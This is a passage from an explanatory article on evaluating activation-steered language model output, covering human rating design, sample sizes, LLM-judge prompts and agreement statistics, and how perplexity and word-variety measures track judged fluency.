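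Anand and colleagues combined scores with pairwise preferences. Their rater saw two texts together but scored each separately, and they derived the preference from the scores. Equal scores counted as a tie, so the rater didn't have to invent a preference. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) recommends running several kinds of evaluation, such as preferences, five-point scales and true-or-false statements, because each can expose weaknesses that the others miss.

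### Hidden names, baselines and attention checks

Raters shouldn't know which method wrote a text, because they may favour the new one. When raters compare texts in pairs, each method should come first in half the pairs. If the steered text always came second, a general preference for the first text would look like a fault of steering. When raters score texts one at a time, a random order stops tiredness from affecting one method more than another.

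Every round of rating should include unsteered texts, because the same score can mean different things in different rounds. In the sentiment experiment by Dathathri and colleagues, texts from their full method averaged 3.29 for fluency in a comparison with its own variants, and 3.75 in a comparison with a simpler method that reweights token probabilities. With about 90 texts in each round, that gap is too large to be chance. The raters may have differed, or they may have judged the texts relative to the others they saw. Either way, comparing one round's steered average with another round's unsteered average would be misleading.

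Human-written texts show how high a good text scores with these raters and instructions. If human continuations average 3.9, a steered average of 3.7 is close to the highest you could realistically expect. Including human texts can also reveal what raters pay attention to. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), raters guessed whether a person or a machine had written each text. Unless they were certain it was a person, they had to say what they would change to make the text more human-like.

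Attention checks identify raters who click without reading. A study of steering can include an obviously broken text, such as a paragraph that repeats "carrot", and exclude anyone who calls it fluent. It can also show one text twice and check that the two ratings are similar. Researchers should fix the exclusion rules before they see the results. Removing raters just because they disagree with the majority would make agreement look higher than it is.

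The paper should then report agreement between raters, using an intraclass correlation for numerical scales or kappa for categories, along with the exact questions and the number of people excluded. Many papers omit basic details. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined human evaluations from EMNLP 2019, a language-processing conference, and found no number of ratings per text for 34% of the experiments. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation and listed further remedies from them, including a pilot study and a public plan written before data collection.

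### How many ratings are enough?

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.2 points in average fluency on a five-point scale, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1. For two methods with separate, independent ratings, the number needed per method is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 1}{0.04} = 392$$

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the study would detect a real difference of size δ four times out of five. Larger differences take far fewer ratings to detect. A drop of 0.75, like the one Dathathri and colleagues found for sentiment, would take about 28 ratings per method.

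A study needs fewer ratings if the same person rates both methods' continuations of the same prompt, because the difficulty of the prompt and the strictness of the rater largely cancel. If the two ratings have a correlation of ρ, the study needs 392 × (1 − ρ) pairs. At ρ = 0.5, that is 196 pairs, or half as many ratings as an unpaired study.

A study needs more ratings when each person gives several, because ratings by the same person are not independent. Suppose each person rates 20 texts, all from one method, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.05 because some people rate more generously than others. The study then needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many ratings. The required number also rises when several people rate the same text.

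| Design | Ratings needed per method |
|---|---|
| All ratings independent | 392 |
| Pairs, with a correlation of 0.5 | 196 |
| 20 ratings per person, with a correlation of 0.05 | 764 |
| 3 ratings per text, with a correlation of 0.4 | 706, on about 235 texts |

Having every rater score both methods cancels out differences in how strict they are, but raters may also differ in how much they prefer one method's style. Suppose this preference varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With three raters, the standard error of the difference between methods is then at least 0.4/√3 = 0.23 points, which is larger than the 0.2-point difference the study is meant to detect. Rating more texts can't bring the error below 0.23, so the study needs more raters.

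*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* simulated rating studies with realistic variation between texts and between raters, estimated partly from ratings that Dathathri and colleagues had collected. With 100 texts, detecting a difference equivalent to 0.2 points on a five-point scale took at least ten ratings per text, even when variation was low. The most common design at EMNLP 2019, three raters and 100 texts, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more under the higher variation typical of the datasets. A steering paper that uses this design and reports "no significant loss of fluency" could easily have missed a moderate loss.

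### What 60 pairs can support

Anand and colleagues ran a much smaller study to check their LLM judge. One author rated 60 pairs of texts with the method names hidden and the order balanced. The study compared the ordinary chatbot, the steered chatbot and the base model with one another, using 20 pairs for each comparison.

| Comparison | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot minus steered chatbot | +0.50 | 0.00 |
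| Ordinary chatbot minus base model | +0.86 | +1.00 |

If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 20 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.47 points. The ordinary chatbot's lead over the base model is then clear on both scales, but its lead over the steered chatbot in fluency is only just distinguishable from zero. The difference of 0.00 in relevance between the two chatbots is compatible with a loss of almost half a point from steering, but hard to reconcile with the loss of 0.74 in the LLM judge's ratings.

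The check therefore makes it unlikely that steering ruined the text, but it doesn't rule out an effect on relevance. It also doesn't show that steering reduces fluency less than going back to the base model does, because the gap between 0.50 and 0.86 is within the margin of error.

With only one rater, the study also could not measure agreement between raters. The rater knew the aim of the project and may have recognised the steered texts, which often had plainer wording and fewer headings. A second rater from outside the team would have helped with both problems and added little work.

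### Cost, missed faults and different definitions

Human rating is affordable only for a few conditions. Diallo and colleagues paid £7.50 for rating 48 texts, or about 16 pence per text before Prolific's fees. At that rate, 392 ratings for each of two methods would cost about £120. Comparing ten methods at eight strengths would take over 31,000 ratings and cost about £4,900. Researchers can instead screen all the strengths with perplexity and use human raters only for the settings they intend to report.

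Paid raters without training can miss subtle faults, particularly when they hurry. Completion times in the emotion study ranged from 14 to 156 minutes, so the fastest rater had less than 18 seconds on average to read each text and give seven ratings. Even a careful reader can't spot a false summary, such as the one in which people praised Finnair, without seeing the original article. Detailed instructions and practice on texts with known faults should help, but they make each rating slower and more expensive.

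Researchers also define fluency differently. Dathathri and colleagues used a scale from "not fluent at all" to "very fluent", Pei and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and Diallo and colleagues asked about comprehensibility instead. Raters may judge the same text differently depending on the question. "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot" is easy enough to understand, so it might do better on comprehensibility than on fluency. If researchers published the texts along with the ratings, another team could rate some of them on its own scale and measure how far the two scales differ.

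## How does an LLM judge score steered text, and how is the judge checked?

Several recent steering papers take their judge prompts, with small changes, from AxBench, the set of steering tests by Wu and colleagues. Researchers can tell an LLM judge to penalise repetition, which improves a text's perplexity score. But the judge's scores are useful only as far as they agree with human judgement, and that agreement varies by property.

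### Three prompts, three scores

AxBench sends each text to the judge three times, with a different prompt each time. The judge scores the text 0, 1 or 2 on each call.

| Score | What the judge receives | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | The concept and the text | Absent | Minimal or awkward | Fully and naturally included |
| Instruction | The instruction and the text | Unrelated | Loosely related in topic | Clearly related |
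| Fluency | The text alone | Incomprehensible or repetitive | Noticeable errors | Almost perfect |

Each prompt also lists what the judge should ignore, such as relevance and completeness when rating fluency. The judge writes a short explanation, then gives its rating in a fixed format so a program can extract the number.

Wu and colleagues first tried a single prompt that covered both the instruction and the concept, but the judge usually did not penalize a missing concept if the text followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because a steered model can otherwise score well with incoherent fragments that relate to both the concept and the instruction.

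The instruction score measures whether the answer is on the instruction's topic, not whether it is correct. The judge's instructions are to consider only relatedness "in terms of topic" and to disregard how informative the text is, so a reply that names Sydney as the capital of Australia should get a 2. In one of the paper's examples, a Gemma model steered towards positive sentiment was asked to explain natural selection. Its answer stayed on topic but was nonsense as biology. It called natural selection "a resounding success" and praised the enthusiasm of the participants.

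### How the three scores combine

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33.

The overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If two of the three scores are 2, reducing the third from 2 to 1 lowers the overall score by 0.5, and reducing it from 1 to 0 lowers the overall score by another 1.5. So a judge that confuses bad texts with mediocre ones distorts the overall score much more than one that confuses mediocre texts with good ones.

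The result also depends on whether researchers combine the scores before or after averaging over texts. Suppose a steered model ignores the concept on half its prompts (0, 2, 2) and repeats the concept's name endlessly on the rest (2, 2, 0). Every text has an overall score of 0, but the three scores average 1, 2 and 1. The harmonic mean of those averages is 1.2, which makes the steering look moderately successful. Yang and colleagues, who use the AxBench scheme with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, avoid this problem by combining the scores for each text first.

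### Checking a judge against people

Macocco and colleagues compared their judge, OLMo2-32B, with their own ratings. They drew 1,200 texts at random from all their combinations of model, steering method and concept, and divided them among the paper's six authors, who followed the judge's instructions without knowing how each text had been produced. They also rated 200 texts for toxicity. The table gives the results for 1,188 of the 1,200 texts and for all 200 rated for toxicity.

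| Score | Same | Differ by 1 | Differ by 2 | Share the same | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 83.5% | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 84.5% | 0.620 |
| Instruction following | 817 | 326 | 45 | 68.8% | 0.456 |
| Absence of toxicity | 172 | 28 | 0 | 86.0% | 0.856 |

The judge matched the authors slightly more often on fluency than on the concept, yet kappa is much lower for fluency. Kappa allows for the matches that would occur by chance. In the linear version used here, a difference of 2 counts twice as much as a difference of 1:

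$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average difference observed}}{\text{average difference expected by chance}}$$

"By chance" means that the judge and the authors each keep their own proportions of 0s, 1s and 2s but assign the scores to texts at random. For fluency, the average observed difference is (169 + 2 × 15) / 1,188 = 0.17 points, and a kappa of 0.620 implies a chance difference of about 0.44. For the concept, the observed difference is 0.21 and the implied chance difference is 0.96.

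Chance agreement on fluency is high, probably because most of the texts were fluent. A judge that gave every text a 2 would have high raw agreement with people, but its kappa would be 0. Kappa can also be low simply because the texts hardly differ in quality, so a reader needs both figures, along with the share of texts that received each score.

To measure how well people agree with one another, all the authors rated the same 30 additional texts. The kappa between them averaged 0.82 across the measures. The judge's three kappas for the first task average 0.62, so it agreed with the authors less than they agreed among themselves. This comparison is rough, because 30 texts is a small sample and people who designed a study together are likely to read its instructions in the same way.

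### The definitions that got full marks

In nearly half of the disagreements on instruction following (176 of 371), an author gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Most of these texts restated or refined the instruction instead of carrying it out. For example, a model asked to "Explain a belief" defined the word "belief" without explaining any particular belief.

Macocco and colleagues say that, after accounting for this mismatch, agreement on instruction following is close to that on the other measures. Counting the 176 cases as matches would raise raw agreement from 69% to 84%, which supports their claim. But the mismatch is a systematic error, so averaging over many texts does not remove it.

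Macocco and colleagues added a rule to the AxBench judge prompt: a text gets only a 1 if it merely comments on the instruction or specifies it further. They rated texts using the judge's instructions, so the judge presumably had this rule too and failed to apply it.

The order in which the judge gives its score and explanation can also matter. Wu and colleagues found that asking for the explanation first worked much better than asking for the score directly. Macocco and colleagues found closer agreement with people when the score came first, which also let them stop the judge after about 10 tokens instead of 150. Neither paper reports agreement figures for the two orders, and the better one may depend on the judge model, so both are worth testing on a small set of human ratings.

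### A judge that was stricter than people

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) checked their judge, Qwen2.5-32B, by having 23 people rate 296 texts from four steering methods and an unsteered model.

Raters saw three screens for each text. The first showed only the text and asked about fluency, the second added the instruction, and the third asked about the concept. Raters could not go back, so they could not lower a text's fluency score after learning that it was off topic. Before starting, everyone rated two test items, one of which repeated a sentence three times and had to get a 0 for fluency. Raters who failed either item were excluded under a rule fixed in advance.

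The raters and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order. On individual texts they agreed much less.

| Score | Rank correlation, judge and raters | Exact agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.548 | 54.8% |
| Instruction | 0.548 | 67.4% |
| Fluency | 0.194 | 71.1% |

The raters gave 77% of the texts a 2 for fluency, while the judge gave 59% of them a 1. On average, the raters scored fluency 0.33 points higher than the judge did. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the judge being stricter and to the raters giving so many top scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with.

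That can be only part of the explanation. If the judge and the raters had put the texts in the same order of fluency and differed only in where they drew the lines between 0, 1 and 2, the rank correlation would still have been about 0.45 or higher, given the reported proportions. It was 0.194, so they also disagreed about which texts were less fluent. Some of that disagreement is probably noise in the human scores, because 202 of the 296 texts had only one rater.

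Differences in the instructions may also have contributed. The raters and the judge got the same description of each score, but only the raters were told to disregard formatting such as lists and headings. Xenos and colleagues added that instruction because people otherwise treated lists as bad writing, and a judge might do the same.

It is reassuring that the people and the judge ranked the methods in the same order, but the top two were easy to tell apart. The best method had an overall score of 1.01 from both the people and the judge, while the runner-up's two scores were 0.50 and 0.66. A judge that can detect a gap this large may still fail to separate two methods that differ by 0.1.

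The study also shows that measured agreement depends heavily on the statistic used. With 77% of scores at the top, two raters who assigned scores at random in these proportions would match on more than 60% of texts. Exact agreement of 71.1% therefore gives an ordinary kappa of only about 0.2, with no credit for near misses. Xenos and colleagues instead report a Gwet's AC2 of 0.78 for fluency. This statistic gives credit for near misses and assumes less chance agreement when most scores are the same. The 0.78 is not directly comparable with the 0.62 for Macocco and colleagues' judge because the two figures are on different scales.

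### When is agreement good enough?

A kappa of 0.62 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a competent person would have done on the same texts. The alternative annotator test makes that comparison. Researchers leave out one human rater at a time and check, for each text, whether the judge or the omitted rater comes closer to the remaining raters. Suppose three people score a text 2, 1 and 1, and the judge scores it 1. When the first person is left out, the judge wins the comparison because its score matches the other two.

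The judge passes against a rater if it does at least about as well as that person, with some allowance because it costs less. It passes overall if it passes against at least half of the raters.

The test needs several ratings of every text, which steering studies rarely collect. Macocco and colleagues had one rating for each of their 1,200 texts, and only 19 of the texts in Xenos and colleagues' study had three or more raters. Having a few people rate the same 100 texts would be more useful for the test than spreading the same number of ratings over 300.

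### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Some papers check only whether the judge scores the same text consistently. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, steered two small models away from toxic language and used GPT-4o-mini to score fluency from 0 to 2. They had the judge score the same 250 texts three times. The scores matched for 87.6% of the texts, and Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.77.

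This shows that the judge's scores are largely consistent across runs, but not that they are correct, because a judge that always answered 2 would also be consistent. Goyal and colleagues ran the judge at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable next token, yet about 31 of the 250 texts did not get the same score in all three runs. Averaging several runs would reduce this noise but not any systematic error.

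The 250 texts also came from a single setting, in which the researchers switched off one toxicity-related feature in a Gemma model. Elsewhere in the paper, the judge rated nearly all of GPT-2 Small's output non-fluent under strong steering, whereas Gemma's output mostly remained fluent. The drop in GPT-2's fluency is probably too large to be explained by errors in the judge's scoring. The claim that Gemma's output remained fluent depends more on whether the judge can detect mild damage, which repeated scoring can't show.

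Agreement between two judge models has the same limit, because it can come from shared errors as well as from accuracy. Suppose two judges each label 80% of texts correctly as fluent or not. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of texts if their mistakes are independent, and on all of them if they make the same mistakes. Models trained on similar text may well share errors.

Goyal and colleagues scored one set of outputs for toxicity with two automatic detectors, found a rank correlation of 0.91, and concluded that their results reflect genuine toxic behaviour. The correlation shows that the results don't depend on which of the two detectors they used, but it would be just as high if both detectors missed the same veiled insults.

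### Fluent for whom?

A judge's scores can also be accurate without measuring how well the text serves its purpose. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered models to write training examples in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Slovak. They trained small classifiers on the examples and tested the classifiers on real data. They also had Gemma 3 27B judge the examples for fluency, the right language and the right label.

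When Cegin and colleagues steered an early layer of Llama 3.1 70B towards the target language, the judge's scores fell by roughly 10% on all three measures. Yet classifiers trained on the steered examples outperformed those trained on unsteered ones by an average of two to three points at the best steering strengths. The judge may have been wrong about some of the examples, and Cegin and colleagues warn that its labels can be invalid. It could also have been right, because slightly noisy examples may be more varied and so more useful for training, a benefit that would not make up for the loss of fluency in a chatbot.

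A check on English texts doesn't show that a judge is equally strict in other languages, such as Maltese. Yang and colleagues, who also scored replies in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, which removes any constant difference in strictness between languages. This comparison doesn't correct for a judge that detects broken Korean less reliably than broken English, because the unsteered replies contain little broken text to miss.

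### Scores that bunch together

In Macocco and colleagues' experiment, 72% of texts got the top score for instruction following, so the score can't distinguish a method that follows instructions well from one that is merely adequate. Their judge was too lenient about relevance, while Xenos and colleagues' judge was stricter than people about fluency, so no single adjustment will suit every judge and property.

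A three-point scale makes the judge's scores bunch together even more. A text with one clumsy phrase and a text with several grammatical errors can both get a 1. Averages over many texts can still differ by small amounts, but only if steering changes some texts enough to change their scores.

For two other sets of tests, on emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt describes several points on the scale and gives three sample passages about a shopping trip with their fluency scores:

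- **15** for a passage that keeps repeating its words ("the market was was going to buy").
- **55** for one that is understandable but awkward ("buy some the milk").
- **95** for natural prose.

Such examples show the judge what a middling text looks like, which a phrase like "noticeable errors" does not specify. The prompt also includes a warning not to count strong emotion as a departure from the task. Otherwise, the judge could treat successful steering as a loss of relevance.

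A scale with more numbers doesn't necessarily give more information, because a judge might use only a few round values. The human study tested only the three-point scale, so nobody knows whether prose scored 80 is reliably better than prose scored 70. This judge also gives all its scores in a single reply, so one score could influence another, whereas AxBench uses separate calls.

Xenos and colleagues also apply a strict cut-off to the finer scale. They report the strongest effect a method achieves while fluency and relevance both stay above 85. Suppose a method has an effect of 60 and a fluency of 88 at one steering strength, and an effect of 80 and a fluency of 84 at a higher strength. Its reported effect is 60, but it would have been 80 if the judge had scored fluency two points higher. Xenos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with other cut-offs, and their method still came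 out ahead.

### Length, familiar style and missing scores

A judge may give higher scores to longer replies or to replies in the style of its own model family. Steering can change both length and style, so a score change caused by this bias could be mistaken for a change in quality. Macocco and colleagues reduced the risk by capping texts at 100 tokens and choosing a judge that was not among the models they steered. Xenos and colleagues used a Qwen judge, although one of their three steered models was a Qwen model. Cegin and colleagues used a Gemma judge to score text from two Gemma and two Llama models.

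Comparing steered and unsteered text from the same model removes any fixed bonus the judge gives its own model family, but not a bonus that shrinks as steering moves the text away from the family's usual style. To detect a preference for the family or for length, researchers can subtract human scores from the judge's scores on the same texts. If the gap is 0.1 for short texts and 0.4 for long ones, either the judge is rewarding length or the human raters are penalising it.

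In Macocco and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the judge often returned no rating for instruction following, which they attributed to its safety training. They left the instruction-following results for that experiment out of their analysis. Averaging the remaining ratings would have been misleading, because a judge is most likely to refuse to rate the most toxic texts.

Suppose method A produces 60 mild texts with an average relevance of 1.8 and 40 toxic ones with an average of 1.0, but the judge scores only the mild ones. A's reported average is 1.8, although its true average is 1.48. A would wrongly rank above method B, which produces 100 mild texts with an average of 1.6. Reporting the number of missing scores for each method would reveal the problem, and human raters or a different judge could supply the missing scores.

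Researchers can also introduce bias by using the judge to choose the steering strength. Yang and colleagues pick the strength with the highest overall score on the same texts they evaluate, and acknowledge that this makes their results somewhat optimistic. Wu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the strength on one set of instructions and testing on another. But the same judge scores both sets, so if it scores texts with a particular fault too highly, the procedure will favour strengths that produce that fault. Human ratings of texts at the chosen strength and the strengths on either side would show whether this has happened.

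### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct its results. Suppose that, on texts rated by people, the judge passes 90% of the fluent ones and 20% of the non-fluent ones. It then passes 76% of the texts from a steered model. If *t* is the true share of fluent texts,

$$0.76 = 0.9\,t + 0.2\,(1 - t)$$

so *t* = (0.76 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.80. The judge understated the model's fluency by four percentage points.

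The correction is only as precise as the error rates it uses. If those rates come from 200 hand-rated texts, 160 fluent and 40 not, the corrected estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about six points, not counting sampling error in the 76%. The margin grows as the judge's pass rates for fluent and non-fluent texts get closer together, so the results of a judge that passed 60% of fluent texts and 50% of non-fluent ones would be almost impossible to correct.

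A more serious problem arises when the judge's error rates differ between steering methods. Two methods might each produce fluent text 80% of the time. The judge might pass 90% of the fluent texts from both, but only 5% of Method A's failures, which are endless loops, and half of Method B's, which are sentences with a word forced in where it doesn't belong.

| | True share fluent | Share the judge passes | After the correction |
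|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 73% | 76% |
| Method B | 80% | 82% | 89% |

The two methods are equally fluent, but the judge scores B 9 points higher. Correcting both scores with the overall error rate of 20% widens the gap to 13 points, because the correction divides every difference by 0.7, including differences caused by the judge's errors. Error rates measured on ordinary text would be no more reliable for this correction, because unsteered models rarely produce either kind of failure.

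Researchers can correct for the judge's bias by having people rate some texts from every method, ideally at every steering strength the paper reports. For each method, they take the judge's average over all texts and add the average difference between the human and judge scores on the hand-rated sample. Suppose scores run from 0 to 2. If the judge gives method A an average of 1.5 and people score A's sample 0.3 points higher than the judge does, the corrected average is 1.8. If the judge gives method B an average of 1.6 and people score its sample only 0.1 points higher, the corrected average is 1.7. With 100 hand-rated texts per method and a standard deviation of 0.6 in the differences, each correction has a standard error of 0.06. That is precise enough to reveal a large bias, but not to be sure that A is ahead of B.

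## Do the automatic scores agree with judgement on the same steered texts?

Examples such as the carrot loop show that perplexity and cosine similarity can mislead, but finding out how often they do requires comparing automatic scores with judgements of the same steered texts. Macocco and colleagues did this for many combinations of model and steering method, using an LLM judge. Perplexity had no rank correlation with the judge's fluency scores, while the cosine similarities agreed with the judge fairly well.

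### Eight models and six conditions

They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3-3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Each of the eight models wrote text without steering, with prompting, with fine-tuning, and with three kinds of activation steering:

- Contrastive Activation Addition adds the average difference between two sets of activations at every new token.
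- Inference-Time Intervention adds a vector derived from a classifier that separates activations for text with the concept from activations for text without it.
- Linear AcT, the method by Rodríguez and colleagues, learns a linear map that moves activations for other text towards those for text about the concept.

The 60 target concepts were ten categories, such as "vegetable" and "vehicle", and five members of each. For each condition and concept, each model generated 1,000 continuations of generic prompts such as "Tell a story", each up to 100 tokens long. OLMo2-32B was the judge, and OLMo2-13B was the reference model for perplexity. A separate experiment tested toxicity removal.

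Eight models under six conditions give 48 settings. Macocco and colleagues averaged each score within each setting, then computed rank correlations between the averages.

| Automatic score | Judge's score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the continuation to the concept's name | Concept | 0.97 |
| Share of texts that a toxicity classifier calls harmless | Absence of toxicity | 0.96 |
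| Similarity of the continuation to the prompt | Instruction following | 0.83 |
| Type-token ratio | Fluency | 0.81 |
| Perplexity | Fluency | 0 |

The 0.97 is good evidence that similarity to the concept's name measures the target effect, at least for concrete concepts like these. It doesn't show that the texts were good. The judge's concept score ignores grammar, so a text that just repeats the concept's name in a loop can get high scores on both measures. The similarity of a setting's continuations to one another also predicted the concept score very well, because texts about the same concept resemble one another, and so do loops of its name.

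### What a correlation of zero can hide

A rank correlation of zero does not mean that perplexity carries no information about fluency. It means that, across the 48 settings, fluency neither rises nor falls steadily as perplexity increases. With *n* settings, and *d* for the difference between a setting's two ranks, the formula (without ties) is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here is an invented example with five settings:

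| Text | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly loops | 3 | 0.4 |
| Plain and correct | 6 | 1.9 |
| A few slips | 8 | 1.7 |
| Many errors | 12 | 1.4 |
| Mostly garbled | 30 | 0.8 |

Ranked from lowest to highest, the settings have perplexity ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and fluency ranks of 1, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The squared differences add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. Without the looping setting, it would be −1, meaning that fluency always falls as perplexity rises, as expected.

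Macocco and colleagues describe two exceptions to the expected link between low perplexity and high fluency. Looping text has low perplexity and low fluency, while the ornate text of fine-tuned models has high perplexity and high fluency. Instruction-tuned models, which wrote shorter but more complex replies, also had higher perplexity and were among the most fluent. On their own, these patterns would make the correlation between perplexity and fluency positive. For it to be zero, higher perplexity must have gone with lower fluency in many other comparisons.

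The correlation between perplexity and fluency may therefore change sign from one method to another. Computing it separately for each method, over a range of steering strengths, would test this. If the correlation were strongly negative for prompting and positive for a method that produces loops, perplexity would be useful for tuning prompts but misleading for comparing the two methods.

### The reach of 48 averages

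If the 48 settings were independent, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.28 and 0.28 for perplexity, and between about 0.68 and 0.89 for the type-token ratio. The real uncertainty is larger because six settings share each model, and each instruction-tuned model is a further-trained version of a base model.

Half of the settings use instruction-tuned models, which always stayed more fluent under activation steering than the base models. This difference alone can give a measure a high correlation with fluency. If every instruction-tuned setting were more fluent than every base setting, a measure that separated the two groups but ordered the settings within each group at random would have an expected rank correlation with fluency of 0.75, not far below the 0.81 for the type-token ratio.

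A correlation between averages can also be much higher than one between single texts, because averaging removes most of the random scatter. In Macocco and colleagues' data, the average similarity to the concept's name was 0.07 for texts with a concept score of 0, 0.20 for a score of 1 and 0.39 for a score of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in the top group. If the similarities in that group follow a bell curve, about one in nine of its texts falls below the middle group's average. A correlation of 0.97 between averages therefore doesn't make the measure reliable for a single text.

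The judge, like the encoder, tended to score continuations too highly when they merely defined a word in the prompt, so some of the 0.83 may come from this shared error. Perplexity and fluency had no correlation, even though the judge and the reference model both belong to the OLMo2 family, which might be expected to make their scores more similar.

The correlation of zero also casts doubt on Macocco and colleagues' suggestion that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models. The correlation was calculated from averages over many texts, so it is evidence about comparisons between settings, not about single texts. Perplexity could still work for a narrower comparison, such as one between two unsteered models that write in a similar style and rarely loop.

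### Counting different words

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The carrot loop has 18 words but only three different ones, a ratio of 0.17. "What is the sound of the carrot?" has six different words out of seven, a ratio of 0.86. Perplexity ranks the two texts in the opposite order.

This measure penalizes repeated words, so it worked well on base models that kept repeating the target word. But it doesn't measure grammar. "Sister wedding I go no sleep because dog, bride she ask why eyes red" repeats no word, so it gets a perfect 1. The fluent sentence "The bride wore her grandmother's lace, and the band played until midnight" uses "the" twice and gets 0.92.

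The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) shows that, in very large collections of text, the ratio is proportional to a power of the length:

$$\text{type-token ratio} \propto L^{\beta - 1}$$

Here *L* is the number of words, and β is below 1 because new words appear more slowly as a text grows. If β were 0.8, doubling the length would lower the ratio by 13%. The exact law holds only for long texts, but short texts also repeat words like "the" more as they grow. The instruction-tuned models' replies were shorter as well as more fluent, so length may account for part of the correlation of 0.81. Researchers can remove this effect by computing the ratio over the same number of words in every text, such as the first 50.

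Macocco and colleagues doubt whether the ratio will be sensitive enough for future methods that damage text in subtler ways than looping. A study of unsteered stories gives some reason for that doubt. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. A measure of word variety that adjusts for length had slightly negative correlations with ratings of surprise, originality and value, none statistically significant. These ratings concern creativity more than fluency, but they suggest that once text is free of loops, using a wider range of words doesn't make readers rate it higher.

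Macocco and colleagues also propose training steering methods to maximise the ratio. This could make the ratio less useful as a measure, because a method can raise it by avoiding repeated words, even words like "the" and "of" that grammatical English needs to repeat.

### Other steering experiments

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found a weak link between perplexity and an LLM judge's coherence scores in one model and a closer link in the other. They steered instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including "evil", "humorous" and "passionate". GPT-4.1-mini scored the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers computed each answer's perplexity using the unsteered version of the model that wrote it.

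Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they strengthened a persona than when they suppressed it. In Qwen, perplexity rose by a similar amount in both directions, so it did not reflect this difference. In Llama, perplexity rose markedly when they strengthened the persona, and broadly followed the loss of coherence. They conclude that perplexity fails to predict the loss of coherence, but the Llama result supports this less well than the Qwen result.

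Their judge also lowers the coherence score for hallucinations and confusion, so some of the disagreement comes from measuring different properties rather than from measurement error.

Within a single method, perplexity can closely track damage to the text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers for less toxicity, more fear or more sadness. Both perplexity and repetition worsened sharply once the steering strength exceeded the value chosen for the experiments. The repetition did not keep perplexity low, perhaps because the text was also garbled. In this case, perplexity would have helped a researcher avoid strengths that damaged the text.

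Small differences between methods are harder to interpret. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary steering vectors with vectors corrected for overlap between the values they represent.

| Condition | Mean perplexity | Mean fluency |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.27 | 4.16 |
| Ordinary vectors | 2.48 | 3.98 |
| Corrected vectors | 2.60 | 4.00 |

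Unsteered text scores best on both perplexity and fluency, but the ordinary vectors do better than the corrected ones on perplexity and worse on fluency. The fluency gap of 0.02 could easily be noise. The results support the claim that steering slightly harms the text, but they can't show which kind of vector harms it less.

Larger perplexity gaps can also be absent from an LLM judge's verdicts. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) compares unsteered text generators on 200 pairs of documents per comparison. The judge read each pair in both orders, and only verdicts that were the same both times counted. Generators with better perplexity did not show a matching advantage in the judge's verdicts on coherence.

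### Human ratings of rewritten text

Studies that compare these scores with people's ratings are more common for style transfer than for activation steering. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compares automatic scores with human ratings of sentences that several models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, rewrote to reverse their sentiment or remove toxicity. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the human ratings. Perplexity was computed with GPT-2.

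| Task | Perplexity and fluency | GPT-4 and fluency | Cosine similarity and content | GPT-4 and content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Sentiment, Hindi | −0.10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment, Bengali | −0.07 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Toxicity, English | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Toxicity, Hindi | −0.13 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

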